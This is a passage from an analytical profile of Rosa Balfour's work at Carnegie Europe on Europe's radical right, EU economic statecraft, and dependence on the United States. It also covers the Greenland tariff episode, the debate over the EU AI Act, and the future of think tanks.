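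The parties did worse when they had to act together. Balfour and Lehne judged that the radical right had achieved less than its combined strength would suggest. Soon afterwards, in July 2024, radical-right members of the new Parliament formed three separate groups with 187 seats between them, one fewer than the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. A single group could have competed for the chairs of important committees, but the three remained rivals, and other parties could work with one and shun another.

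Nationalist parties will often clash, because each puts its own country first. Russia divided Europe's radical right most sharply. In December 2023 Orbán blocked €50 billion in EU aid for Ukraine, and he gave way only in February 2024. Meloni supported the aid. Poland under Law and Justice had been one of Ukraine's most determined supporters, although it also banned imports of Ukrainian grain to protect its farmers. All these parties want fewer migrants to arrive, but Italy, where many land, wants other countries to share the burden. In June 2023 it voted for new asylum rules that Hungary and Poland opposed.

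A study of parties chosen for their influence is likely to find influence, and it cannot show what would have happened without those parties. The 2016 report had the same weakness. Hungary is also difficult to generalise from. Orbán had governed with large majorities since 2010 and used the veto more freely than any other leader, so some of the radical right's apparent power over EU foreign policy may be the power of one experienced leader. Meloni, by contrast, has supported the EU's position on Ukraine while in office.

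Balfour was more alarmed by the parties' growing respectability. For decades many mainstream parties had refused to govern with the far right, a practice called the cordon sanitaire. In an editorial published in La Repubblica and other newspapers just before the June elections, she warned that normalising these parties could have "nefarious effects on institutions in the long term" (Eunews, 2024). After new coalition agreements in the Netherlands and Croatia, Carnegie Europe counted far-right parties in the governments of seven of the 27 member states.

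Such counts depend on definitions and dates. *Rise to the challengers*, a later survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives six states. It lists Slovakia as one of three led by the radical right, although Robert Fico's party, Smer, calls itself social democratic. Geert Wilders had meanwhile pulled his party out of the Dutch government in June 2025. But the survey also found radical-right parties leading recent polls in Germany, Britain, France and Italy, so a lower number of governments is weak evidence that the trend has reversed.

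### After Trump's return

Before the 2024 American election, Balfour and Lehne expected a second Trump presidency to make the radical right more disruptive in Europe. Balfour, Lehne and Ventura (2025) returned to the question in *The European Radical Right in the Age of Trump 2.0*, published on 22 September 2025, eight months after he took office. They conclude that his victory made these parties feel empowered, but that their divisions and lack of vision limited their ability to take advantage of it.

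The parties had good reasons to feel encouraged. In February 2025 Orbán, Marine Le Pen and other leaders held a rally in Madrid under the slogan "Make Europe Great Again". A week later the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European governments for shutting such parties out and met Alice Weidel of Alternative for Germany. Later election results were mixed. Karol Nawrocki, backed by Law and Justice, won the Polish presidency in June, but George Simion, an admirer of Trump, had lost in Romania in May after leading the first round.

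Polling suggests that Trump made little difference to the parties' overall support. The European Policy Centre's *Trump has no effect on far-right support in Europe* found that their average share of voting intentions across Europe was almost the same in April 2025 as in October 2024. Its explanation is that Trump makes radical ideas seem more normal but also embarrasses his European friends, and that these effects roughly cancel out. But six months is a short period, and changes in what people consider acceptable could take years to affect how they vote.

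Trump's trade policy was especially awkward for parties that promise to defend national industry, because tariffs on European goods hurt their own voters. His threats against Greenland, a Danish territory, were worse for anyone who claims to stand for sovereignty. Carnegie Europe's opinion piece *Why MAGA's far-right European ties will endure* (2026) mentions both issues, along with Trump's attacks on Meloni and the Pope, and argues that the friendship had become an electoral liability by August 2026. It still predicts that the links will last. This is compatible with what Balfour and her co-authors wrote, since parties can share enemies and ideas even if they cannot follow a common policy.

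Balfour and colleagues advise pro-EU parties to stop "chasing" the radical right, much as her group had in 2016. The obvious counterexample is Denmark, where the anti-immigration Danish People's Party fell from 21 per cent of the vote in 2015 to below 3 per cent in 2022, after the Social Democrats took a much stricter line on immigration. But newer parties with similar views picked up some of its voters, and Danish policy ended up much closer to what the People's Party had demanded. Whether the Social Democrats' approach succeeded depends on whether the aim was to beat the party or to prevent its programme.

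The parties' divisions may also protect the EU less than the 2025 paper implies. On 13 November 2025 the European People's Party used radical-right votes to pass the Parliament's position on weakening rules that make large companies report on and address environmental and human rights harm. The groups to its right could help pass it without sharing a vision of Europe, because they disliked the same law and a larger party wanted their votes.

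In a 2026 episode of Carnegie Europe's podcast Europe Inside Out, Balfour discussed whether a more right-leaning EU is an existential threat or such fears are exaggerated. She spoke with Catherine Fieschi, a specialist on populism, and Cas Mudde, whose definition her 2016 group had used.

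## Economic power, dependence on the United States and technology, since 2024

While Balfour was studying parties that want a weaker European Commission, governments were giving it more to do. It bought vaccines for the member states during the pandemic, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 it helped them pay for weapons and replace Russian gas. *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* (Balfour, Baroncelli and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when the EU treats trade and industry as matters of security.

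### The price of economic security

Carnegie Europe published the collection on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won a second term. Its eleven authors write about economic statecraft, the use of tools such as tariffs, subsidies and investment rules to pursue foreign policy goals. The EU had long assumed that trade makes conflict less likely, because both sides lose if it stops. But a country that can more easily do without the trade can threaten to stop it. Russia did so with gas, and China can do so with rare earths, the metals used in electric motors and missiles.

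The EU can protect itself by making more at home, buying from more countries and stopping rivals from acquiring important companies. Much of this conflicts with the rules of its single market, which restrict government subsidies so that firms compete on equal terms. Between March 2022 and August 2023 the Commission approved €733 billion in state support, and Germany accounted for half of it, which poorer member states cannot match. In early 2024 the Commission also let Germany subsidise a Swedish battery maker, Northvolt, that might otherwise have built its factory in the United States. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection two days after the collection came out, so such subsidies risk backing companies that fail as well as being unfair to other member states.

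The EU's reputation abroad may also suffer. The EU has introduced a charge on carbon-intensive imports such as steel and cement, so that foreign producers don't gain from weaker climate rules. Governments including those of Brazil and Indonesia regard EU climate conditions as protectionism. Balfour warns that the EU's export controls, investment screening and support for microchips and clean technology could breach or bend World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that the EU says it wants to uphold.

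Other governments are also adopting industrial policies. The collection cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that counted more than 2,500 industrial policy measures worldwide in 2023, almost half of them by China, the EU and the United States. Balfour and her co-authors think such measures put the EU's reputation at greater risk than that of others, because its influence has depended more on common rules and an attractive market than on military power. That seems right, although they offer little evidence of how much goodwill the EU has lost through any particular measure.

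Balfour wrote the introduction and conclusion with Sinan Ülgen, a former Turkish diplomat, and is the sole author of a chapter on the EU's political legitimacy. In it she argues that European integration has rested on agreement about how the EU and its members share power, what norms they follow, what compromise the main political parties can accept, and what the EU stands for abroad. Economic security unsettles all four. It requires the Commission to look into investment and industry, which national governments guard closely. It also requires money, but the EU's budget is only about 1 per cent of its economic output. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had estimated in September 2024 that Europe needed another €800 billion of investment a year.

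The most interesting part of her chapter is about who decides EU policy. The Commission has a good deal of independence in trade policy, while national governments control foreign policy. This division made sense when tariffs served only economic purposes. In October 2024 just ten governments voted for extra duties on Chinese electric cars, and Germany and four others voted against, but the Commission could impose the duties because the opponents fell short of the majority needed to block them. A diplomatic measure against China with so little support would have failed. As more trade decisions become security decisions, governments will want more control over them, and the disagreements Balfour described in her thesis will spread to trade, where the EU used to act more easily.

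The radical right makes a settlement harder because many of its parties want to protect national industry but oppose giving the EU the powers to do so at European level. Balfour thinks member states could end up competing with one another, each subsidising its own firms.

Her advice is less precise than her diagnosis. She and Ülgen want the EU to "balance" economic security with wider foreign policy goals, which is hard to disagree with but too vague to help a minister decide whether to subsidise a battery plant. Their more specific proposals are better. They want governments to agree on a category of acceptable subsidies for green and digital industry, and the EU to discuss the carbon charge with the developing countries it affects.

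Sabine Weyand, the Commission's top trade official, spoke on a panel on the subject a week later, according to Carnegie Europe's *The Strategic Shift in Europe’s Economic Statecraft* (2024). By then Trump had threatened Canada and Mexico with tariffs unless they did more to stop migration and drug smuggling. In *Europe’s Fledgling Economic Statecraft and the Trump Challenge* (2024), Balfour and Ülgen called this a textbook case of economic statecraft. They expected Washington to press Europe to follow its line on China. They also warned that when Europeans talk about technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology they rely on, developing countries hear "digital divide".

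### Plan B

The collection treated American unreliability as one problem among several, but by the spring of 2025 it had become Balfour's main subject. European leaders had prepared for Trump with flattery and promises to buy American goods. In *Europe Tried to Trump-Proof Itself. Now It’s Crafting a Plan B*, Balfour (2025) writes that two weeks in February convinced them they could no longer rely on the United States. On 12 February Trump spoke to Vladimir Putin about Ukraine, and on 28 February he berated President Volodymyr Zelensky in front of television cameras.

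Balfour saw the beginnings of a new strategy in support for Ukraine, higher defence spending and trade with the rest of the world. Britain and France were leading a "coalition of the willing" to plan military and diplomatic help for Ukraine. It appealed to her because most European states could work together in it without waiting for the whole EU. Hungary, which could hold up an EU decision on sanctions, had no veto over a group it hadn't joined. This is a practical answer to the problem in her thesis, though it works only for things governments can do outside the EU's institutions.

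She was less impressed by the promises to spend more on defence, since European countries buy and make weapons separately. In her chapter in the 2024 collection, Catherine Hoeffler points out that the EU's armed forces use seventeen kinds of main battle tank, compared with one in the American forces. Balfour also noted that the EU and India had agreed to finish a free trade deal by the end of 2025, which they concluded in January 2026. She warned that "transatlantic nostalgia" could slow progress if the US government became friendlier.

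Balfour thought the EU's next big negotiation with Trump went badly. In July 2025 the EU accepted an American tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. It had threatened to retaliate against American goods worth €93 billion. Georg Riekeles, a former Commission official now at the European Policy Centre, where Balfour used to work, said in The Irish Times' *How the EU succumbed to Trump’s tariff steamroller* (2025) that the threat came far too late. He thought the EU should have retaliated in April, when China did and the markets were already in turmoil.

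Balfour called the EU's trade deal with the United States "rather humiliating" in Carnegie Europe's *Europe’s Place on the Global Chessboard*, a podcast recorded in September 2025. EU leaders had said they gave way on trade because they needed American help with security. She thought they had chosen not to use their power, and feared that Europe could become "some kind of vassal state". She gave them more credit on Ukraine, where they had all taken the same message to Trump, even if they were mostly buying time. She noted that the EU was standing by its digital rules, and admitted she "wouldn't have bet on this". Days before the recording, the Commission had fined Google almost €3 billion for abusing its position in online advertising.

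Erik Jones, a political economist who wrote for the 2024 collection, replied that the Commission had little power to use because governments would not support a fight. He partly blamed the unanimity requirement. But the EU doesn't need unanimity to retaliate on trade, and the governments that feared for their exports could discourage the Commission without a veto. Balfour's doctoral research would suggest the same explanation. Her remark that "the EU decided" to hold back doesn't address whose objections mattered, as her earlier work did.

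### Who made Trump back down over Greenland?

On 14 January 2026 Balfour took part in a discussion titled "Can Europe Ever Trust the United States Again?", listed by Carnegie Europe. Three days later Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had sent troops to Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory he wanted for the United States. The countries were Germany, Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Britain and Norway, according to the German broadcaster DW. The tariffs would have been 10 per cent from 1 February and 25 per cent from 1 June, according to *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel. Bruegel said it could hardly imagine a clearer case of economic coercion and urged the EU to be ready to retaliate.

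The EU still had its €93 billion package of retaliatory tariffs from 2025, which it had only suspended after the July deal. The suspension was due to expire in early February. This helped the EU, because for once its governments would have had to agree to stop retaliation rather than to begin it. The European Parliament also suspended its work on the July trade deal. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to go further and use the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a previously unused 2023 law that allows measures such as excluding a country's firms from public contracts.

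American share prices fell by about 2 per cent on Tuesday 20 January, when markets reopened after a holiday weekend. Investors also sold American government bonds and dollars, which they usually buy when they are frightened. The Week's *Did markets’ ‘Sell America’ trade force Trump to TACO on Greenland?* uses TACO, a mocking acronym for "Trump always chickens out". On Wednesday, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump announced the "framework of a future deal" with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, and dropped the tariffs. EU leaders held their emergency summit the next day.

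According to the title of Balfour's column in The Guardian on 24 January, the EU had "finally used an economic threat", but "the markets forced" Trump's "climbdown". Others gave Europe more credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that advocates of a tougher line saw Trump's retreat as proof that retaliation works better than conciliation. It also described unusually broad opposition, from European nationalist parties to members of both parties in the US Congress.

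The timing supports Balfour's argument, since Trump retreated a day after the sell-off and before EU leaders had met. He had done something similar in April 2025, when he paused most of his new tariffs after a sharp fall in bond prices. But investors were presumably afraid of a trade war, and they would have had less reason to sell if they had expected the EU to accept the tariffs quietly, as it had largely done in July. The European threat may therefore have worked through the markets. If so, it was more important than her title suggests, but the EU can't count on the same result when investors are calm.

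In the title of her Le Monde article of 8 February, Balfour described dependence on the United States as "deeply rooted in the European mindset". She had already complained in the September podcast that Europeans were still "stuck" in a transatlantic mindset and that many leaders would cling to the alliance whatever happened.

Europe's dependence is also material. According to Hoeffler's chapter, 78 per cent of member states' military purchases since the invasion of Ukraine had come from outside the EU, and the United States had supplied 80 per cent of that share. A government that relies on American aircraft and missiles has good reason to be cautious with Washington, whatever its mindset. But these governments chose to keep buying American weapons after Trump's first term had shown the risk, so habit probably explains some of the material dependence too.

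### Technology and AI

Balfour has said relatively little about technology, and less about artificial intelligence. Raluca Csernatoni is the main writer on AI at Carnegie Europe, and she wrote the technology chapter in the 2024 collection. EU Cyber Direct, a cyber diplomacy project in which the Carnegie Endowment is a partner, lists Balfour as a project coordinator, which is a management role. She has expressed her views on technology mostly in remarks about Europe's dependence on other powers.

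She made several of them in Carnegie Europe's *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, a podcast that accompanied an article of 27 May 2026 by her two guests, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, and Noah Barkin, who follows China's relations with Europe at the Rhodium Group, a research firm. Balfour asked them whether Europe was in danger of becoming an American or Chinese colony. Bradford thought the word too strong, but she called Europe dangerously dependent on some American technology, such as cloud services and payment systems. Barkin hoped it would not come to that, but already saw signs of Europe losing industry and political autonomy to China. He said that Europe had become wholly dependent on China for solar panels.

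Balfour's own contribution was to connect these weaknesses. Europe depends on the United States in technology and finance, including AI, and on China in green industry and exports. She called this dependence asymmetric and said it made priorities hard to set. A European government that wants American support against cheap Chinese cars, for example, has less freedom to enforce its rules on American technology companies. Balfour added that Europeans had been caught off guard when the Trump administration combined security, trade and technology rules in one negotiation, because the EU handled them separately. She also asked how the United States would manage without Europe as a market.

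The discussion then turned to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to the risk a system poses. Balfour pointed out that even Draghi had called for a pause in AI regulation. Without giving her own answer, she asked Bradford whether it was time to pause, to double down, or to think ahead about the rules Europe would need.

Bradford is known for the idea of the "Brussels effect", by which foreign companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want access to the European market. She was open to simplifying the rules but rejected the idea that Europe must choose between regulation and innovation. She predicted that repealing the AI Act would not produce many European AI companies within five years. In her view, such companies struggle because they face 27 national markets, too little capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a shortage of skilled workers,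 many of whom go to America. She said one AI Act was better than 27 national ones. She wanted Europe to worry less about copying the largest American models and to concentrate on using AI in its strong industries.

Balfour responded that technology regulation with human rights at its centre is attractive "well beyond Europe". This is the closest she comes to a position on AI policy, and it resembles her 2021 argument that human rights don't belong to Europe. Her own research only partly supports this, since the people interviewed for *The Southern Mirror* did not see Europe as a setter of global rules. But Brazil modelled its data protection law largely on the EU's, and South Korea has adopted an AI law that shares some features with the EU's, so legislators may admire European rules that the public doesn't know about.

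A few weeks later, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Think tanks after ten bad years

Balfour also spoke about AI that May, in a keynote at the annual conference of On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies and supports think tanks. According to the summary in On Think Tanks' *Do think tanks matter?* (2026), she traced her current view of think tanks to 2016, when Britain voted to leave the EU and the United States elected Trump. She was then at the German Marshall Fund and asked herself what her work was for.

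Ten years later she thought the environment was worse. Social media and AI have disrupted how societies organise, check and pass on knowledge, and universities, newspapers and expert bodies have lost some of their authority. She acknowledged that more people can now take part in public debate, but thought the same changes had contributed to declining trust in governments, journalism and expertise, and that powerful people can exploit the confusion. She also stressed that it matters who owns the technology and how they make money from it.

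AI can't have started this decline, since Balfour's account of it begins in 2016 and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. But AI could easily make it worse, because people can use it to produce convincing text and images with very little effort. It also raises a problem for think tanks that Balfour only touches on. If anyone can generate a competent policy brief in a minute, readers need another reason to trust one from Carnegie. Her answer is that institutions need "moral clarity" about what they stand for and should be open about their values and methods.

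In her 2017 essay for LSE IDEAS, Balfour put much of the blame on the experts themselves. In 2026 she still wanted them to doubt their assumptions, asking, "What if the challenger actually has a point?" She also repeated her complaint that instant commentary takes time from deeper research. In 2017 she had thought policymakers should remain the main audience, but she now described think tanks as a bridge between policymakers and society, and wanted them to explain political choices to citizens in ordinary language.

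Her concern about funding had also changed. In 2017 she had warned against depending on any single funder. By 2026 governments and donors were moving money from aid and diplomacy to defence, and many institutes had to worry about having enough funders at all. This makes her advice to choose only projects that fit an institution's mission both more important and harder to follow. The summary does not mention dependence on access to officials, which she had also described in 2017.

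Her most recent confirmed engagement was a book launch in Brussels on 25 November 2026. The announcement for Carnegie Europe's *The Scramble for Europe* (2026) lists her as a discussant alongside Tony Barber, a former Europe editor of the Financial Times. The book, by her Carnegie colleague Dimitar Bechev, is about how Russia, China and Turkey are challenging the order in Europe.
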